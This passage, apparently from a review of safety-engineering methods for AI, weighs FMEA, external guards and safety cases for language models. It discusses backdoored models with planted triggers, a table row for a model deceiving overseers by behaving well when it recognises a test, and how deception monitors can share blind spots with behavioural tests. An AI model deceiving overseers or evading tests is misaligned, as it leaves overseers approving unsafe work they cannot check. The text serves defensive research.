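Some evidence suggests locations for harmful dispositions. Adding activity in Nadaf's persona subspace was enough to make a model misaligned. Tsatsos also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A single direction in the activations could reveal the trigger, and it worked for models with different hidden goals if they came from the same original model. But deception that arises without a planted trigger may not produce such a simple signal. A direction that reveals bad behaviour also doesn't show which weights a developer would have to remove to prevent it.

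The FMEA table below illustrates the difficulty by comparing the entries for the bracket-closing mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues found with those for a disposition to deceive human overseers. A dash marks an entry that an analyst could not fill in.

| Entry | Closing an angle bracket | Deceiving an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Two subcomponents in the MLPs of the last two layers | — |
| Intended function | Select the right type of closing bracket | — |
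| Failure mode | Contributes too little | — |
| Cause | Fine-tuning changes the weights | — |
| Immediate effect | Probability of the right bracket falls from 0.547 to 0.046 | — |
| Effect on the system | Code that does not run | Overseer approves unsafe work |
| Severity | Usually low | Potentially very high |
| Likelihood | — | — |
| Detection | Easy, because other software can check the brackets | Hard if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test |

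The bracket entries are nearly complete because the function is simple and researchers have measured the effect of removing the two subcomponents. But they measured it on only one piece of text, and nobody has data on how often the mechanism fails. The full explanation of the prediction on that text involved 158 subcomponents, so a complete analysis would need many more rows.

For deception, an analyst using FMEA can describe the harm but not the part responsible, its intended function or its failure mode. Persona directions might be the part, but nobody has shown that they produce deception. There is no intended function to record because nobody meant the network to deceive. The failure mode is even harder to specify, because FMEA records how a part stops doing its job, but a mechanism for deception would be dangerous when it worked well.

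Analysts could instead list safeguards, such as a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests. Refusal has an intended function and an obvious failure mode, so analysts could fill in more of its row. But Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that the way a model computes refusal depends on how its developers trained it after the initial training. Analysts would therefore need to check the row for each model. A list of safeguards would also omit any hazard that has no safeguard.

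### Treating the whole model as one component

Engineers can avoid the search for internal modules by treating the whole model as a single unreliable component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They consider it currently infeasible to understand AI systems well enough to rule out internal faults. Testing alone can't provide the missing assurance for the most critical systems, where they put the usual requirement at less than one failure in a billion uses. An engineer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure to have 95% confidence in such a rate.

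They therefore want simpler systems outside the model to check what it does. Suppose a model prepares payments for a company. A short conventional program can reject any payment that exceeds a limit or goes to an unknown account, whatever the model's reasoning. Engineers can verify that program by ordinary methods, so the company does not have to trust the model nearly as much.

Guards are harder to build when they have to perceive their surroundings. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, must detect other vehicles, which itself requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different detectors and several layers of protection, with conventional components at the lowest level. They accept that real designs may also have to depend partly on the AI itself being reliable.

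The National Academies describe a related approach, in which several learned components work inside a conventional architecture. In their example, a self-driving car has eight separate computer vision components, which pass their results to other software that combines them and plans a route. Engineers specify the training data for each learned component and measure its error rate in each driving scenario. Each component also has its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. The car's design defines these subsystems, so the engineers don't have to find modules inside a network.

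This works less well when a single model performs many functions. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 limits the size of components and requires each to have a coherent purpose, partly to prevent designs that consist of one huge component. A language model that writes code, answers medical questions and manages a calendar is close to such a design. Under the car industry's rule for mixed safety ratings, the developer would have to build the whole model to the standard required for its most dangerous use, because nothing separates that use from the others. After fine-tuning the model to manage the calendar better, the developer would also have to reassess whether its medical answers were still safe.

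Guards also need a definition of unacceptable output. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system can recover from an error only if its requirements are clear enough for it to detect the error. An excessive payment is easy to define, but no short program can detect bad medical advice or a subtle flaw in a safety report. A company could use another language model to check, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

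Placing the boundary around the model can also leave out the people who use it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that many serious failures come from drawing a system's boundary too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases, Jatho's team found previously unrecognised hazards in how the technology interacted with people and institutions, which a map of the network's modules would not have shown.

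### Using modules to find hazards and choose tests

Modules can be useful even when they can't support a complete safety analysis. One accurate discovery can be enough to reveal a hazard, but researchers need to account for the whole network to show that no hazard remains. Gao and colleagues studied a single circuit for nested lists and correctly predicted a mistake that the whole model would make, even though most of the model was still unexplained.

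Knowledge of shared parts can also help developers choose tests. A developer who tried to fix bad medical advice by changing one of the three attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found would know to test financial and sports advice too. If the heads no longer mattered in a new version of the model, the developer would lose only the time spent on the extra tests.

A developer with limited time could also recheck first the monitors most likely to lose accuracy after a model update. Duan trained a program to predict which monitors these would be, using only information available before any test of the updated model. In three of four comparisons, the program did better than the best simple method, which assumed that each monitor would do as badly as similar ones had done.

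A monitor with many false alarms can serve a similar purpose. Tsatsos's classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. That rate would be too high for blocking users automatically, but acceptable for sending requests to a slower, more careful check.

In a safety case, evidence from inside a model can add support to a claim that other evidence already supports. Barrett and colleagues suggest that using different arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach. If tests of the model's behaviour justify 90% confidence in a claim and internal evidence separately justifies 80%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, provided their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if, for example, researchers train a monitor for deception on examples from their behavioural tests. Both the monitor and the tests could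 then miss a kind of deception that the tests never produced.
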